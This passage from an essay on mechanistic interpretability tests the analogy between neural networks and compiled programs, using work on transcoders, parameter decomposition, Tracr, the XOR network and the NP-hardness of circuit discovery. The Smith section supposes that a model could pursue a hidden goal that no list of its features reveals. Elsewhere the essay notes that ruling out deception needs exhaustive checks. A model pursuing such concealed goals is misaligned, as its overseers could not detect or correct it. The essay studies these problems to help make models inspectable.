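where s is the activation of the source, pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to output j, and E is the average over a large body of text. If the model never considers an output plausible when the source is active, pⱼ is close to zero and even a very large w hardly matters. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Nobody could learn this from the weight alone, since it depends on the text and on the rest of the model.

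Effectiveness doesn't measure whether a weight improves or harms the predictions, so the researchers also measured how much removing the weight raises the error. A weight's size didn't reliably indicate whether it helped. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text pointed to pieces of Chinese characters and were helpful, but the largest weights of a feature for the ends of French and other European words pointed to Arabic script. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful.

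Many of the weights could be removed with little effect. The model's total prediction error, measured in nats, was 3.38. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised it by 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights helped on average, though often only very slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but even that is about eight million weights.

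Olah's claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. If the features at both ends are clear, a virtual weight gives the direct effect of one on the other. But a reader also needs to know whether that effect ever matters, and even a tiny model has too many weights to read one at a time. Better units might reduce the number of weights. Turner and colleagues note that several of their transcoder's features were still polysemantic, and that a model that looks dense in terms of individual tokens might look much simpler in terms of, say, languages or parts of speech.

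### Splitting the parameters instead

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, start from the parameters rather than the activations. They object that a transcoder replaces part of the network with a different kind of function, which may reach the same results in another way. Their method splits each of the network's own weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces:

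W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, so it reads from one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. Given an input x, it computes the number v · x and adds that multiple of u to the output. In Olah's terms, a piece is like an instruction that comes with its own variables, so researchers don't have to find the variables first. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows the pieces to handle features in superposition.

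There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a split in which the network needs only a few pieces for any given input. A separate network estimates how much each piece matters at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a piece scores 0, removing all or part of it should not change the model's output.

Removing all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once can miss some that the network uses. If two pieces push the output equally hard in opposite directions, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does, so the network is using both. The method therefore removes the pieces in random combinations, and also in combinations optimized to do as much damage as possible, which is called adversarial ablation.

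The stricter test also rules out a lookup table with a separate set of parameters for every training example. Each set would produce the right output only for its own example, and all the others would be declared unneeded. This would reproduce the model's behaviour without explaining it, and it fails when the test leaves some of the other sets switched on.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. It found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed 205 on average at each position. Allowing more pieces did not increase the number in use, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features they were given, a sign of feature splitting. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders, judging by how well a language model could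 spot the odd one out among examples that activated them. But keeping only the needed pieces raised the model's error from 2.71 to 2.94 nats, a level the original had reached with about 12% of its training compute.

One behaviour the researchers traced is how the model closes brackets. After "< u , v" it predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing two pieces from the model reduced this to 0.046 and made other closing brackets more likely, so the model apparently still registered that a bracket was open but not which kind. When the researchers searched without adversarial ablation, they found a neat diagram of 14 pieces, but it failed completely under that stricter test. The diagram found with adversarial ablation had 158.

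They also edited the model by hand. One piece of it responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the direction this piece writes with the one that makes the model output "o", so that emoticons became surprised faces. For comparison, they trained the same change from examples using LoRA, which learns a small addition to a weight matrix. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but text in general more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

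The edit is good evidence that the researchers understood what this piece does, since they could predict the result of changing it. It is weaker evidence about the method as a whole, because they chose the task after noticing that the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons.

The decomposition also becomes unreliable when the search for damaging combinations runs for longer. After 20 steps of search, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 nats, but after 320 steps it was 40. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces can therefore still severely distort the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, because a strong enough search can exploit interference from parts of the network that normally play almost no role, but they don't yet know how much robustness is enough. They also haven't shown that the method works on models much larger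 than this one. In some decompositions, a single piece still seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when v · x was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative, which is the problem the method was meant to solve.

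## Where networks differ from compiled programs

Dictionary learning and parameter decomposition both look for underlying units that are easier to interpret than the ones the architecture provides. But a trained network never had source code, and critics have questioned whether there is anything equivalent to recover. They have also challenged several other assumptions that Olah's comparison carries over from software.

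### A program to recover

Some transformers are compiled programs. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns readable code into transformer weights. The code is written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention and MLP layers can do. One program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For "x a c x" it gives 1, ½, ⅓ and ½.

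The compiled network has a residual stream with 14 coordinates, 12 of which encode the input. An MLP layer sets the thirteenth, is_x, to 1 wherever the current token is x. An attention head then averages is_x over the text so far and writes the result to the fourteenth. Tracr gives every variable its own coordinates, so Olah's table is literally true of this network.

Trained networks are less tidy than compiled ones. To make their compiled models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept all the other weights fixed and penalised any departure from the original layer outputs. One compressed model, made from a program that sorts numbers, still sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point the same way. The original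 program had a separate coordinate for each position a number might move to, while the compressed model apparently represented the position by the size of a single coordinate. So even a little training can make a compiled network depart from its source code. Lindner and colleagues could identify the change because they knew which variable to look for, but nobody knows this in advance for an ordinary network.

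Without source code to check against, whether researchers have found the right variables depends on what a feature is. Olah says a satisfying definition is "surprisingly hard" to give, and he considers several. A feature could be a meaningful property of the input that the network encodes as a direction, but this excludes features that people don't understand. It could be any function of the input, but then an arbitrary mixture such as "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed. He also suggests that a feature may be whatever would ideally have its own neuron in a network with enough neurons. These last two definitions don't rely on human concepts, but they seem to assume there is one right decomposition.

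A simple example shows why this is doubtful. Suppose a network sorts twenty pictures into red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes, and one of its layers represents colour on one axis and shape on another. One could describe the layer with two variables (colour and shape), four features (one for each type of object) or twenty features (one for each picture). All three descriptions correctly predict what the network does with these pictures.

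Dictionary learning might not find the description that the network uses. Suppose a network represents a red cube as the point (1, 1), a red egg as (1, −1), a blue cube as (−1, 1) and a blue egg as (−1, −1). A dictionary with unit-length directions for red, blue, cube and egg needs two active features for each object, with a total strength of 2. A dictionary with one unit-length direction for each type of object needs a single feature with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries have four entries and rebuild the activations exactly, but a sparse autoencoder penalises total strength, so the second would have the lower penalty. The difference would matter if the network were given a green cube. Later layers that read shape separately from colour could still recognise it as a cube, but the second dictionary has no entry for it.

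In a larger network, both kinds of description may be right at once. A language model might represent a thousand animals using fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some circuits could look up facts about elephants, while others could use the size attribute for animals, houses and economies.

A description can be useful even if it doesn't match the network's own variables. Software testers often divide possible inputs into groups that a program should treat alike, then test a few from each group. If a researcher can confirm that the network treats all red eggs alike, they don't need to examine every one. Some knowledge may have no description shorter than a list. For example, a model that has memorised celebrities' birthdays probably has no rule for working them out.

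Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards of evidence would single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on its own.

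They also tested two algorithms with different intermediate variables. The first checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The second checks whether only A is 1 or only B is 1.

| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

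To test whether a set of neurons carries a variable, a researcher replaces their activations with those from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with a combined 159 different assignments of variables to neurons.

Compiled programs are ambiguous too. A compiler may translate "x + x" and "2 * x" into the same instruction, and no decompiler can recover which one the programmer wrote. This hardly matters, because the two are equivalent and the engineer can pause the program and read the values in memory. The two explanations of the XOR network, by contrast, give different intermediate values. The researcher can read the activations but has to choose how to translate them into zeros and ones, and different choices can lead to different programs.

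Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Those who do want one could adopt stricter tests. The experiment doesn't show how much ambiguity would remain in a network trained on a richer task, where an explanation must account for far more behaviour.

Research on another small network gives some reason to think that there can be a right answer. The network does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. It represents the two numbers by sines and cosines, which its MLP layer has to combine. Researchers first checked every possible input and found that the layer in effect multiplies these values together, but did not explain how. One of them later proposed that the neurons use the identity

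xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximate each square with straight segments. A later study found that the layer instead approximates an integral of trigonometric functions, which equals the required value. The first account was correct but incomplete, and the second was a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong. The researchers were evidently learning something about the network rather than choosing freely among equally good descriptions. Still, it took them three attempts to explain one layer of a toy model, and it is hard to find a confirmed example of this kind outside toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.

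### Variables without meanings, and knowledge without variables

Even if a network has a correct set of variables, some of them may not have a meaning that people can state. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, separates claims that researchers often conflate. The weak claim, which Smith considers well supported, is that networks represent many things as directions. The strong claim is that everything a network does consists of operations on such directions. Many researchers also assume that people can understand each direction's meaning on its own. If the strong claim and this assumption were both true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network.

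One of Smith's counterexamples is the counter in a loop. A program that repeats a step ten times has a variable that goes from 1 to 10. The variable has a definite purpose, but it doesn't stand for anything in the program's input or output. A network might have variables like this, and a researcher who tried to interpret one by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly could easily fail. This is a good objection to a common method, but it barely weakens Olah's comparison. Programmers understand loop counters by reading the instructions that use them, and Olah likewise holds that variables ultimately get their meaning from how the program uses them.

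Smith takes this idea further and argues that a feature's meaning may change with the circuit that uses it. While studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, Smith found features that appeared to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But the texts that activated these features most strongly often suggested something more specific. If a feature's meaning depends on its context, a layer with 100 features may need more than 100 explanations.

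Ordinary programs have a milder version of this problem. A processor has only a few registers, so the same register may hold a price at one moment and a memory address at the next. Engineers handle this by tracking which part of the program is running. A similar approach could work for networks if each feature had only a few uses, but if a feature's meaning depended on the state of the whole layer, there would again be too many combinations to manage.

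Smith's most far-reaching objection is that a system can represent something without storing it in any variable, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls tacit representation. For example, a chess program could store a rule for how knights move and look it up when needed. Or it could have circuits that together produce only legal knight moves, with no single part that represents the rule. Smith also discusses AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it chooses move A over move B because a very deep search found better positions after A, some variable records the choice, but there may be none that records a reason for it.

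Smith uses the example to show that tacit knowledge is possible, and doesn't expect to find a literal search like this inside a language model. The possibility matters for proposals to make AI safe by listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones. Many animals behave roughly as if they were trying to maximise their number of descendants, though nothing in their brains has to represent that goal. A model could similarly pursue a goal that doesn't appear in any list of its features.

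A good reply in defense of the comparison is that AlphaZero's search is itself a program, with variables for the positions it has examined and how promising they look. Someone who read that program would understand why it chose move A, although no single variable contains the answer. Tacit knowledge shows that one needs the instructions as well as a list of variables. This is consistent with Olah's argument, which is that people need variables in order to read the instructions. The comparison would be in much more trouble if the circuits that produced the legal knight moves had no intermediate variables that anyone could understand separately. Smith raises this possibility, suggesting that circuits may come first and that features may sometimes be a by-product of them, but doesn't show that it is common.

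In a later review of the post, Smith regretted not being firmer and wrote that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. Smith now thinks one objection probably always refuted the version of the hypothesis in which every feature has its own meaning. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature, something must explain how the feature comes to mean that concept, and appealing to another feature raises the same question again. Smith still considers sparse autoencoders useful for exploring a model, as long as nobody mistakes their features for the model's true variables.

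### What reverse engineers actually do

A reverse engineer normally has a particular question about a binary and wants to answer it while translating as few instructions as possible. Binaries are often hundreds of megabytes long, and Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware, considers it a massive waste of time to try to recover everything, according to Neel Nanda's notes, *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Before he spoke to Yona, Nanda imagined reverse engineers turning an entire binary back into source code, as people who compare networks with programs often do.

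Yona gives the example of an engineer who wants to get past the serial number check in Photoshop. A wrong serial number makes the program display a pop-up message, which requires a call to a known system function. The engineer sets the program to pause at every such call, enters a wrong number, and sees where it stops. The list of functions running at that moment leads back to the check, so the engineer can ignore almost all the rest of Photoshop.

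Engineers also rely on telltale patterns. If code that receives an image leads to a large block of floating-point multiplication, that block is probably decompressing the image, because little else in such a program needs that kind of arithmetic. Yona says beginners tend to follow every detail, while experts make educated guesses and look closely only where it matters.

This corrects the comparison's goal to a more modest one. Researchers who trace how a model closes brackets are doing much the same thing as the engineer with the serial number. But a partial search is enough only for some purposes, such as an attacker's search for a single flaw. Someone who wants to guarantee that a model will never deceive its users has to rule out every way it might.

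Yona also points out that software, unlike a neural network, usually represents its inputs in standard ways. An engineer can expect an image to come with a height, a width and a grid of colour values, but finding the representations in a neural network takes a great deal of work. This supports Olah's view that variables are the central problem for networks. It also makes his appeal to the success of reverse engineers less reassuring, since they have seldom had to solve the hardest part of the problem.

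Engineers who reverse engineer compiled programs also have far better tools. IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja build on decades of research and can spend hours analysing a large binary before a person looks at it. They work out which instructions can follow which, trace how data moves between them, and produce something close to readable C code. The way compilers work also helps. To save space, for instance, a compiler will often store a function once and have the rest of the program call it, so an engineer who has identified the function can recognise it wherever it is used. A network may instead contain many slightly different copies of the same computation.

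People do sometimes recover a whole program. Willison describes how Chris Lewis has been decompiling *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 game from 1999, with the help of the AI model Claude. Lewis writes C code that has to compile to exactly the same instructions as the original and should also look like something a developer of that era would plausibly have written. Neither test carries over to trained networks. No compiler turns readable code into the weights of a trained language model, so researchers have no exact match to aim for. There is also no developer whose habits could help them choose between two explanations. AI may well speed up the work on networks too, but researchers will need another way to tell when an answer is right.

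### Finding an explanation and understanding it

Olah points out that the parameters are a finite description of a network, but even a finite description may take too long to analyse. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied this problem mathematically for networks of ReLU layers. They asked how hard it is to determine whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network, either on one input or on every possible input.

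They proved that both versions are NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The proof uses a well-known hard problem about cliques, which are groups of points in a diagram that are all connected to one another. Adolfi and colleagues showed how to turn any such diagram into a network that has a sufficient circuit of

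k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

neurons exactly when the diagram has a clique of k points. To find a triangle, for example, one would look for a circuit of 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also be a fast method for finding cliques, which almost nobody believes exists. Settling for an approximate answer doesn't solve the problem either. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

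In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi and colleagues extended the analysis to many other questions about circuits. Most were just as hard, even for shallow networks. Finding a small circuit that works on every input belongs to an apparently harder class of problems than finding one that works on a given input. The researchers think this partly explains why circuits that look right on test examples often fail elsewhere.

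Adolfi and colleagues also found that some questions are easy to answer. For a given input, one can quickly find a sufficient circuit and one neuron that it can't do without. If removing every neuron changes the output, then removing them one at a time must change it at some point. The neuron whose removal first changes the output is indispensable to the circuit that remained just before. That circuit may contain many neurons it doesn't need, but it can still be useful to someone who wants to intervene on the network. They conclude that their results "should not paralyze" efforts to interpret networks.

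These results concern the hardest cases, and ordinary programs have hard cases too. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop running, yet programmers answer this question about their own code every day. The results therefore don't show that networks are harder to understand than software. But programmers usually write code that they and their colleagues can follow, whereas training selects a network only for low error. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have some structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

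A correct explanation doesn't help if nobody can understand it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to “cars and elephants”)*, a short 2022 post, contrasts reverse engineering with building AI systems that people understand from the start. One commenter objected that large programs have unforeseen bugs even when every line is well documented, so engineers would need something like interpretability either way. The reply was that human comprehension is the main obstacle for both approaches, and that there is no reason to expect reverse engineering to overcome it more easily.

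This is a serious problem for the comparison with operating systems. Hardly anyone understands a whole operating system. Thousands of programmers each know some part, which they can do because other programmers divided the system into parts with documented connections. A complete and accurate account of a language model might not divide so neatly. But someone with a specific question may need only a small part of the account, as Yona's engineers do.

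Another possibility is to have an AI interpret the network. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes activation verbalizers, which are models trained to translate another model's activations into plain English. A description might be that the model is thinking about cats and doesn't like them. Such descriptions are easy to understand but don't explain how the model reached that state. The verbalizer is itself a neural network that nobody has reverse engineered, and its descriptions may be guesses when the activations are unlike those in its training.
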